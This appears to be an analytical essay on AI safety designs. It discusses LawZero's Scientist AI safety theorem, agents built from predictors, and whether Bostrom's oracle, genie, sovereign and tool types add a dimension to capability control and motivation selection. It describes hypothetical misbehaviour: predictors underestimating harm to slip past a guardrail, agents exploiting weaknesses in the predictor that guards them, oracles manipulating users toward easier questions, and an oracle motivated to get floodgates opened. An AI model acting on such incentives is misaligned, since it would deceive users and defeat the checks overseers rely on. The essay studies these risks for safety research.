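### The safety theorem

Training could pass through a dangerous predictor on its way to the honest posterior, or stop at one. Theorem 5.26 of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* bounds the probability that either happens. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, calculated under the honest posterior, by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that always stays silent.

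The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous predictor has to underestimate the harm to get past it. For the kinds of harm the team has in mind, it has to do this repeatedly, in a pattern that lets a whole plan through.

The proof sorts predictors into bands that have about the same value of J, and so are about equally far from the honest posterior. The theorem states that, at every training step t,

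νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that the predictor at step t is dangerous. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band. If in every band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

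The proof takes only a few lines, because the overall probability is an average over the bands and the probability in each band is at most the product. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small. The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite, but if it were a billion in this example, the theorem would allow a probability of 1.

The team argue that C_bad should be small because consequence invariance removes any signal that would lead training towards dangerous predictors. Training might still favour them by accident if some feature that improves accuracy also correlated with danger.

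The argument that R_shell is small is that many things would have to go wrong together. Bengio illustrates this with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 good moves, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a predictor that checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot, which could gradually do severe harm to users who were healthy at the start. For the chatbot to harm 100 users through 100 messages each, the predictor would have to pass 10,000 harmful messages. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each mistake, independently of the other mistakes, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

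But a predictor's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band have learned that anything phrased as friendly advice is harmless. With that one misconception, they could pass all 10,000 messages, making the dangerous fraction about 1%. According to the paper, its figure is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence. The appendix also includes the caveat that the estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that many predictors share. This is the weakest part of the safety case, and nobody has yet established that R_shell is small for any specific kind of harm.

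The rarity of dangerous predictors would also be hard to measure. The important accuracy bands contain predictors almost as accurate as a fully trained one, and random networks would almost never fall into them. Searching a band can refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding them, but finding none would not prove the claim.

The safety case also rests on the assumption that the honest posterior is safe when used with the guardrail. Approving answers one at a time does not guarantee this. If ten approved answers each doubled the odds of harm, and their effects compounded, a risk of 0.1% would grow to about 51%. Readers who doubt the claim about C_bad can rely on a simpler result, that a predictor with enough computing power approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. This result does not cover predictors that are still far from the posterior.

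The team exclude several dangers from the argument:

- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- hazards that the posterior fails to recognise, and data or priors that somebody has rigged
- questions designed to trick the system
- several predictors that interact, and agents built on top of a predictor

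Training a predictor to have no goals does not address misuse, which is a large gap. In a podcast interview in April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that he now thought a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he could see a way to prevent such an accident.

### Training inside the box

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contrasts its approach with earlier oracle research, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. LawZero would instead train the system inside the box so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences.

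This is a fair description of the 2012 work on confinement. The contrast with the counterfactual oracle is less sharp, because its designers also tried to remove the incentive to manipulate. But their oracle is still designed to seek a high score, and it becomes dangerous if hidden answers leak. If LawZero's training works as intended, a leaked answer does not pose the same danger, because the predictor has no score to gain by influencing its readers.

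Developers separate this kind of predictor from the world during training rather than during use. People can see its answers, but the effects of those answers must not influence its training. This may be easier to arrange than a sealed room, but developers have to maintain the separation whenever they adjust the predictor or choose between versions.

### Objections and replies

A predictor without goals still makes performative predictions. The 2025 proposal relied on imagining a world that the answer does not affect, which would make forecasts inaccurate as soon as people used them. The 2026 design instead has the predictor estimate what would happen if the system announced each possible figure. The outer code then looks for a figure q that remains correct once it is public:

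q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

The term "do" marks the announcement as an action, so the predictor treats it as a cause of later events and not as evidence about earlier ones.

For the newspaper's bank, 10%, 60% and 90% all pass this test, so the code needs another rule to choose among them. It may choose the figure with the least predicted harm, which is 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a more neutral rule, choosing the figure that commits least about the future. That would presumably be 60%, and the bank would then be more likely than not to suffer a run. The neutral rule therefore leads to more predicted harm here, but the least-harm rule puts somebody's preferences into the code, where people can at least read and dispute them.

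Getting the estimates right is harder because people see only what follows from the figure the system announces. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating the figures it does not announce is an open problem.

A more basic gap is that the 2026 paper states what the rewriting must achieve but gives no finished procedure for it. A rewriter has to process vast amounts of text, identify who is speaking and recognise the few statements that count as established facts. If it wrongly marks a claim as a fact, the predictor will trust that claim. The team proposes treating text as somebody's claim in nearly every doubtful case, even when it comes from a scientific paper, and having the system express more uncertainty where the data may be faulty. This should also make planted false information less effective, since a planted text shows only that somebody wrote it, but it would not stop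 an attack on the rewriter itself.

Even perfect rewriting might not keep the predictor's factual statements tied to their ordinary meanings. When asked which part of the programme could prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that those meanings would drift. "This message is harmless" might come to mean something closer to "people would call this message harmless". LawZero expects the data to prevent this, because the same words have to make sense in measurements, translations, contradictions and the claims of many people. Researchers could test whether it does by asking the same question in several forms.

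A trained network might also contain a process that pursues its own goals, as the critics of tool AI feared. The team reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to keep up a pattern of false estimates, which J penalises and which they expect to be rare. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words, so much of this reply again depends on the claim that such patterns are rare.

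### An agent built from the predictor

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, as in Tallinn's master program. They proposed using another copy of the system to block dangerous requests.

By April 2026, Bengio himself wanted to build an agent from the predictor. He told Wiblin that companies want agents and that the same honest predictor could be used to make one. The system would query the predictor for the probability that each possible action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and could then use those probabilities to choose its actions. People could read the goals in the query, and the predictor would still have no goals of its own.

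He also said that he could reuse the mathematics to give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The published theorem doesn't provide that guarantee, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research.

The extension is difficult because an agent searches for actions that score well. Suppose the predictor badly underestimates the harm of one action in a million. Someone who asks about a few hundred ordinary actions will probably never encounter such an error. An agent that compares ten million actions will encounter about ten, and will tend to choose those actions if the errors make them look both effective and safe. The theorem concerns predictors whose errors form a rare pattern, but a search can create a pattern from isolated errors by selecting for them. Bengio acknowledged a related danger in his talk, saying that designers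 would have to make sure agents do not exploit weaknesses in the predictor that guards them, and that he had plans for this.

An agent of this kind would have all three parts of agency, with the intelligence in the predictor and the goals and available actions in the surrounding code. This is still better than an agent whose goals nobody can find. But the reason to expect the predictor to be safe was that it had no goals, and the system as a whole would have them.

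### Evidence by late 2026

LawZero does not appear to have published any experimental results for the Scientist AI by early December 2026. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that they were testing each component at increasing scales. The 2026 theory paper proposes several experiments but reports none. One is to retrain an existing language model on rewritten text and see whether it becomes more honest. This would take less compute than training from random parameters, but it would test a model that had already learned to imitate people. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still in development.

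Money and time are also obstacles. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio suggested that the design might be more capable than current models, but Wiblin doubted this because companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing with each other to try a different approach. The mathematics came out a few months later, so the first explanation no longer holds.

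## Whether the four types add a third dimension

The agent that Bengio hopes to build would seem like a tool because it has a predictor without goals at its centre, and like a genie because it carries out a user's commands. If one system can fit two of Bostrom's four types, the types can hardly be four positions on a single scale. They might still add something to a description of a system's limits and goals. To find out, we can check whether systems of the same type can differ in what makes them safe, and whether systems with the same limits and goals can differ in type.

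### One question, four oracles

Suppose people ask four machines whether a dam will survive the coming flood, and each prints "no". The boxed oracle of 2012 may have any goals, so people rely on confining it and checking its answers. The counterfactual oracle is designed to maximize its score, but it can earn a high one only when nobody reads its answer. BoMAI is designed to maximize reward from its operator, and the sealed room stops outside events from affecting that reward during the episode. If LawZero's training works, the Scientist AI's predictor has no goals, because no training signal depended on the effects of its answers.

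The answers are the same, but different mistakes would make each machine dangerous. If the boxed oracle's containment fails, it is free to pursue whatever goals it has. The counterfactual oracle gains a reason to manipulate its readers if its hidden answers leak, and BoMAI could gain one if it is mistaken about where its reward comes from. The Scientist AI could go wrong even if its containment holds, if its developers kept whichever version had led to the best flood response.

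A design's type therefore doesn't determine whether its safety depends on capability control, motivation, or both. The boxed oracle depends on capability control, the Scientist AI mostly on motivation, and the other two on both.

Users also can't tell whether an oracle is agentic by asking it questions. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), which treats AI systems as components that another program can call, notes that the caller gets a response either way. The paper calls an oracle agentic if it has goal-directed control of its own work, access to an environment, or both. An oracle with no outside access may still break a goal into parts, write its own intermediate queries, revise its plan and decide when to stop.

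Somebody who trusts a system because it only answers questions is relying on a limit on its output. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), builders can turn essentially any general AI into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the world. If so, calling a system an oracle gives no information about its goals.

### Seven designs and four questions

The four plain questions about outputs, selection, period and the next step separate these designs better than their names do.

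| Design | What can it output? | What are its outputs selected for? | Over what period? | Who decides the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed oracle (2012) | Answers | Unknown, possibly anything | Unknown, though resets shorten it | The people asking |
| Counterfactual oracle | Answers | Accuracy when nobody reads the answer | One question | The people asking |
| BoMAI | Text on a screen in a sealed room | The operator's reward | One episode | The operator |
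| Scientist AI's predictor | Probabilities that pass a filter | Closeness to the honest posterior | None, since no later result counts | The people asking, after the filter |
| Genie | Whatever its commands require | Carrying out the command | Until the job is done | The user |
| Sovereign | Actions of any kind | Its final goals | Unlimited | The system |
| Tool (2012) | A report | Describing a calculation | One calculation | The user |

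Bostrom's four types can't form a dimension in the ordinary sense, because they are not values of one variable. "Oracle" refers to a limit on outputs and leaves selection open, while "tool" refers to selection. "Genie" and "sovereign" are opposites on who decides the next step, and "sovereign" usually also implies a long period of operation. A calculator can therefore be both a tool and an oracle, but a system cannot be fully a genie and fully a sovereign.

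The columns for period and next step were hard to assign in advance to limits on action or limits on motivation, and the table doesn't assign them. BoMAI's short period is part of its goal, while the boxed oracle's comes from people who erase its memory. A genie may wait because it wants to or because somebody has prevented it from acting. In each case, though, the mechanism limits either action or motivation.

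The 2012 tool and the Scientist AI's predictor have very similar rows, although the tool only requires leaving out an instruction, while the predictor requires a whole theory of training. A table like this shows what builders want from a design but not how hard each entry is to achieve.

### Changing the type and nothing else

A system's type can seem to change even when its limits and goals stay the same. For example, a language model might write "send £500 to the builder". This is a suggestion if a person reads it, but a payment if a program passes it to a bank. The model seems to be an oracle in the first case and something else in the second, though its text, capability and motivation are the same in both.

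But an output channel includes every route by which a system can affect anything outside itself, and connecting the bank adds one. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that people can connect to AI models, treats the connected tools as defining an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. These tools let a model look things up, reason or act, in either a narrow setting or an open one. General-purpose tools for acting enlarge the action space most. By this account, connecting the bank is a large change in capability.

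A harder case involves no change to the system's connections. A genie with robot arms finishes each job and waits for its user to type the next command. The user then writes a short program that types commands from a long list. The genie has the same arms and still waits for and obeys each command, but together with the program it may now work for months without anybody's approval, much as a sovereign would.

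Whether the type has changed depends on what counts as the system. The genie by itself is still a genie. If the system includes the program, it has become something like a sovereign, but it has also gained a new long-term objective, which is to complete the list. Either way, the type hasn't changed independently of the objective.

If we knew everything a clearly bounded system can affect and what its outputs are selected for, its type would add no information. Nobody knows this much about a large trained model. People can usually see that a system only prints text, or that it stops after each job, long before they know anything reliable about its goals, so its type may be the best information they have.

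### Bostrom's use for the names

None of this is a serious problem for Bostrom. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 15*, he holds that each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle could supply the design for a genie, and a genie could obey an order to only answer questions. He distinguishes the types by their approach to the control problem.

The best argument for this view is that choosing a type settles more than one safety measure at once. If builders can use or leave out each of Bostrom's eight methods, there are 2⁸, or 256, combinations. Choosing a sovereign rules out boxing, which leaves 128, and mostly rules out domesticity, which leaves about 64. Ruling out about three-quarters of the options in one step helps someone planning a project, even if the type's name corresponds to nothing beyond the methods themselves.

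The name "oracle" is less useful for identifying how a system is limited, because boxing and domesticity can both be fully applied to an oracle. The safeguards could include a bunker full of explosives or a rule about training signals, and people who are good at building one may know nothing about the other.

### Grace's two axes

Grace looked for the dimensions behind the names and suggested two. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences, as opposed to reacting directly to stimuli or following rules regardless of the consequences. Oversight is the degree to which people have a continuing say in what it does. The types fall roughly as follows:

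| | Much oversight | Little oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly goal-directed | Genie, or an oracle that is a confined agent | Sovereign |
| Weakly goal-directed | Ordinary tool, or an oracle without goals | Autonomous tool |

The strongest point in favour of Grace's scheme is that it includes a plausible kind of machine missing from Bostrom's list, the autonomous tool in the bottom right corner. Her example is an AI that continually reads scientific papers and produces accurate, engaging science books without trying to bring about any particular outcome.

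Grace regards goal-directedness and oversight as broad substitutes, because the more people direct a machine, the less it has to direct itself. A machine with little of either is harder to design than the other three combinations, because its designers would have to settle nearly everything in advance. She therefore thinks autonomous tools are plausible only for a limited range of tasks. She also expects both goal-directedness and oversight to change as people get better at giving machines the right goals, because a machine must have goals for them to match anyone's, and people would have less need to supervise a machine whose goals were right.

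Grace admits that the types don't fit neatly on her two axes. Tools occupy two places, and an oracle is either a kind of tool or, if it is a tightly constrained agent, a kind of genie. Judging from the table of seven designs, this may be because oracles are defined by what they can output, which neither axis measures. A confined agent that may only say "yes" or "no" could be as goal-directed and as supervised as a genie with a fleet of ships, which would put both at the same point.

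Her first axis also measures how strongly a system pursues its goals, not which goals it has. A sovereign whose goal is human flourishing and one whose goal is making paperclips are in the same corner, though that difference is the main concern of motivation selection. The axes therefore can't replace the two-way split. Oversight is the part of her scheme most likely to be missing from that split.

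### Oracles as agents with few actions

A different approach is to drop the types and measure how much each system can do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that a language model answering questions in a persistent world is an agent whose action space is text. It differs from other agents only in having less control and being able to send less information per action. On this view, oracles, genies and sovereigns differ mainly in the size of their action spaces.

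The case for this view is that it helps us predict problems that are easy to miss when we just call a system an "oracle". An oracle that wants to minimise its future prediction errors has an incentive to manipulate its users into asking easier questions, as well as to make the world more predictable. Suppose that half its questions are about tides, with an average error of 0.01, and half are about elections, with an average error of 0.25. Its overall error is 0.13. If it can get its users to ask about tides 90% of the time, its overall error falls to 0.034, although it hasn't improved at forecasting either subject.

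The example also shows that the size of the action space doesn't capture an oracle's incentives. The oracle gains by changing later questions only because its goal covers later errors. Narrowing the channel might slow this manipulation, but limiting the goal to the current question would remove the incentive for it without changing the action space.

Genewein and colleagues use the word "agent" inconsistently. They describe an oracle as an agent shortly after introducing oracles as systems that may answer at a superintelligent level but "do not pursue goals of their own". Both descriptions fit machines that people call oracles. Genewein and colleagues also seem to count any system that interacts with a lasting world as an agent. On the stricter definition, which requires a system to select its outputs for their effects, a text predictor may answer questions without being an agent.

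Gwern makes a similar simplification when he presents oracle AI and tool AI as two variations on limiting or boxing a system. That description fits the boxed oracle, but it leaves out the point Karnofsky cared about most, that his tool was not trapped. A hostile oracle becomes more dangerous as soon as its channel widens. A wider channel would also make a program with no motives more open to misuse, but the program would still have no plan of its own to carry out.

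### Drawing what a system affects and what rewards it

Tom Everitt and three colleagues at DeepMind found a way to show both halves of the split in one picture. Their paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, uses squares for a system's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise and circles for everything else. An arrow runs from one item to another if changing the first could change the second. (Dotted arrows into a square have a different meaning, and mark what the system knows when it decides.)

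A system has a reason to steer some part of the world if a path leads from its decision through that part of the world to its reward. In simplified form, three of the designs look like this:

```
Forecaster scored after publication:  answer → world → score
Tool trained on fixed labels:         answer → score ← world
Counterfactual oracle:                world ← answer → score ← unread world
```

In each case the score compares the answer with some state of the world, so the forecaster's answer affects its score directly, and it can also raise the score by changing the world. The tool can't raise its score this way, because its answers do not affect the labels it learns from. People may read and act on the counterfactual oracle's answer, but its score depends on a different world in which nobody has read it.

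This account best explains why the counterfactual oracle doesn't fit neatly under either capability control or motivation selection. The oracle is safe only because the world its answers affect is not the world its goal concerns. Capability control and motivation selection are lists of separate measures, while a diagram shows whether the measures together have broken the path. The paper also gives some support to the idea that the types are redundant, since it uses the same diagram for tool AI, ordinary supervised learning and Paul Christiano's "act-based agents", which all have the same causal structure.

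However, a diagram that shows what a system can affect and what it is rewarded for may omit the part that makes it safe. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent with a safety layer, whose goals people can revise through an input terminal. The best diagram of this agent fit the same agent without the safety layer equally well, presumably because the two differed in the formula for the reward and not in which quantities fed into it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* reports that drawing Armstrong's kind of indifference was much harder than expected, and proposes using two diagrams, one for the world a system learns from and one for the world it plans in.

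Everitt and his colleagues acknowledge another assumption, that the system in a diagram has something to maximise. A trained model often receives no rewards once it is in use, so they call its utility "a kind of fiction" that is worth keeping as long as it predicts what the model does. They say this approach works less well for Drexler's collections of services, where each service may look like an agent but the whole does not.

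### Who authorises the next step

Oversight is the more practical of the two candidates for something the split between capability control and motivation selection leaves out, though one can easily argue that the split already covers it. A lock that prevents the system from continuing without approval is capability control, and making the system want approval before it continues is motivation selection. Without either, a rule requiring approval protects nobody.

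One reply is that a system's abilities and aims don't settle whether it had permission. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that better reasoning does not determine what a connected tool is permitted to do. Developers often test agents by comparing their actions with a list of correct ones, but a perfect match doesn't show that anyone authorised the actions. An agent might pay the right builder the right amount on the instructions of somebody with no right to spend the money, using the same channel and pursuing the same goal as in an authorised payment.

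That shows that authorisation is a separate fact, but not that it is a separate safety measure. The bank can refuse payments without the account holder's signature, which is a limit on action, or developers can train the agent to ask who is giving the order, which is a limit on motivation.

The people who approve an AI's actions are harder to fit into the two dimensions of limits on action and limits on motivation. Suppose that a genie makes 200 proposals a week, of which 1% are harmful, and cannot act without its user's consent. A careful user who refuses nine out of ten harmful proposals lets one through every five weeks on average, while a user who approves everything lets two through every week. The genie, its goals and the consent requirement are the same in both cases, but the careful user lets through a tenth as many harmful proposals.

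A defender of the split can count the user as part of capability control, so that a careless user is a weak limit on what the genie can do. This is consistent, but capability control then includes people as well as machines, and it matters who those people are. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a proposal to train a neural network in encrypted form, so that its predictions and actions also come out encrypted. An operator with a secret key chooses which of them to decrypt. This is a very clean external limit, but a thief who stole the key could decrypt the outputs just as easily as the operator.

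Approval may also come from another machine, like the estimator that Fornasiere and colleagues use to check the generator's reasoning. This check limits what the generator can do, and its reliability depends on the estimator having no goals. The distinction between limits on action and limits on motivation still works here if it is applied to each machine separately.

The split between limits on action and limits on motivation deliberately leaves out cases where a person gives the final authorisation. Bostrom intended it only for controlling machines, and authorisation also depends on people. Anyone comparing machines can do without authorisation as a third dimension, but anyone judging a whole arrangement of machines, owners and users needs to record it separately.

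Recording it is also useful in practice because a goal and a gate work differently. According to Arbital, one advantage of genies is that they can question the user during a task as well as before it. A gate can't do this, because it stops the machine at points somebody chose in advance. A genie that wants guidance can stop wherever it notices an ambiguity, though it will carry on past any it fails to notice.

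### A system with no goals

The other candidate for a third dimension is the absence of goals. Motivation selection shapes what a system wants so that it doesn't try to cause harm, which seems to presuppose that it wants something. The obvious way to fit this case under motivation selection is to count wanting nothing as one possible motivation, just as zero counts as a number. A system that wants nothing doesn't try to cause harm, so it meets the definition.

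The arithmetic of expected utility shows that this is too quick. Give a system the same utility, c, for every possible outcome. The probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, so the expected utility of any action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × c = c

A goal-free predictor differs from a utility maximiser with its utility set to zero. Such a maximiser would score every action the same, so it might print anything. The Scientist AI's predictor should print one particular probability for the dam. Something other than a preference among outcomes must select that answer, because the predictor is designed to have no such preferences.

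The two-way split can still work if its second half covers whatever a system's outputs are selected for, including a standard such as agreement with the evidence. The second of the four plain questions is already this broad. Grouping systems whose only goal is to answer questions with systems that have no goals at all is convenient, but it hides a difference between them.

Suppose that two theories fit all the evidence equally well, and that one gives the dam a 20% chance of failing while the other gives it 60%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that their Scientist AI would average over the theories, with no drive to find out which is true. It would answer 40%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. An experiment that identified the correct theory would reduce the expected error to 0.20. An oracle whose goal was accuracy would therefore have a reason to run the experiment before it answered,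 and if the experiment involved opening the floodgates, it would have a motive to get them opened. A box or a better-designed goal could stop it. The Scientist AI would need neither for this purpose, because the possible gain in accuracy plays no part in choosing its answer.

Builders who select a goal also have to check that the system has that goal and that the goal is harmless, while builders who want no goals have to rule out all of them, including goals that nobody has thought of. Grace's axis of goal-directedness is more useful here than the split, because it puts how much a system pursues any goal ahead of which goal it pursues.

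Whether a very capable system can sit at the bottom of that axis is an empirical question. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong suspected that a superintelligence might need goals at some point in its development, even if its builders wanted to end up with a tool. They would then have to remove the goals, and any fragments they missed would make the system an agent that used people to carry out its plans. LawZero hopes to avoid this step by starting from a random network and never rewarding it for consequences. If goals appeared anyway, the predictor's entry under selection in the table would have to change, but its entries for outputs and for who decides the next step could stay the same.
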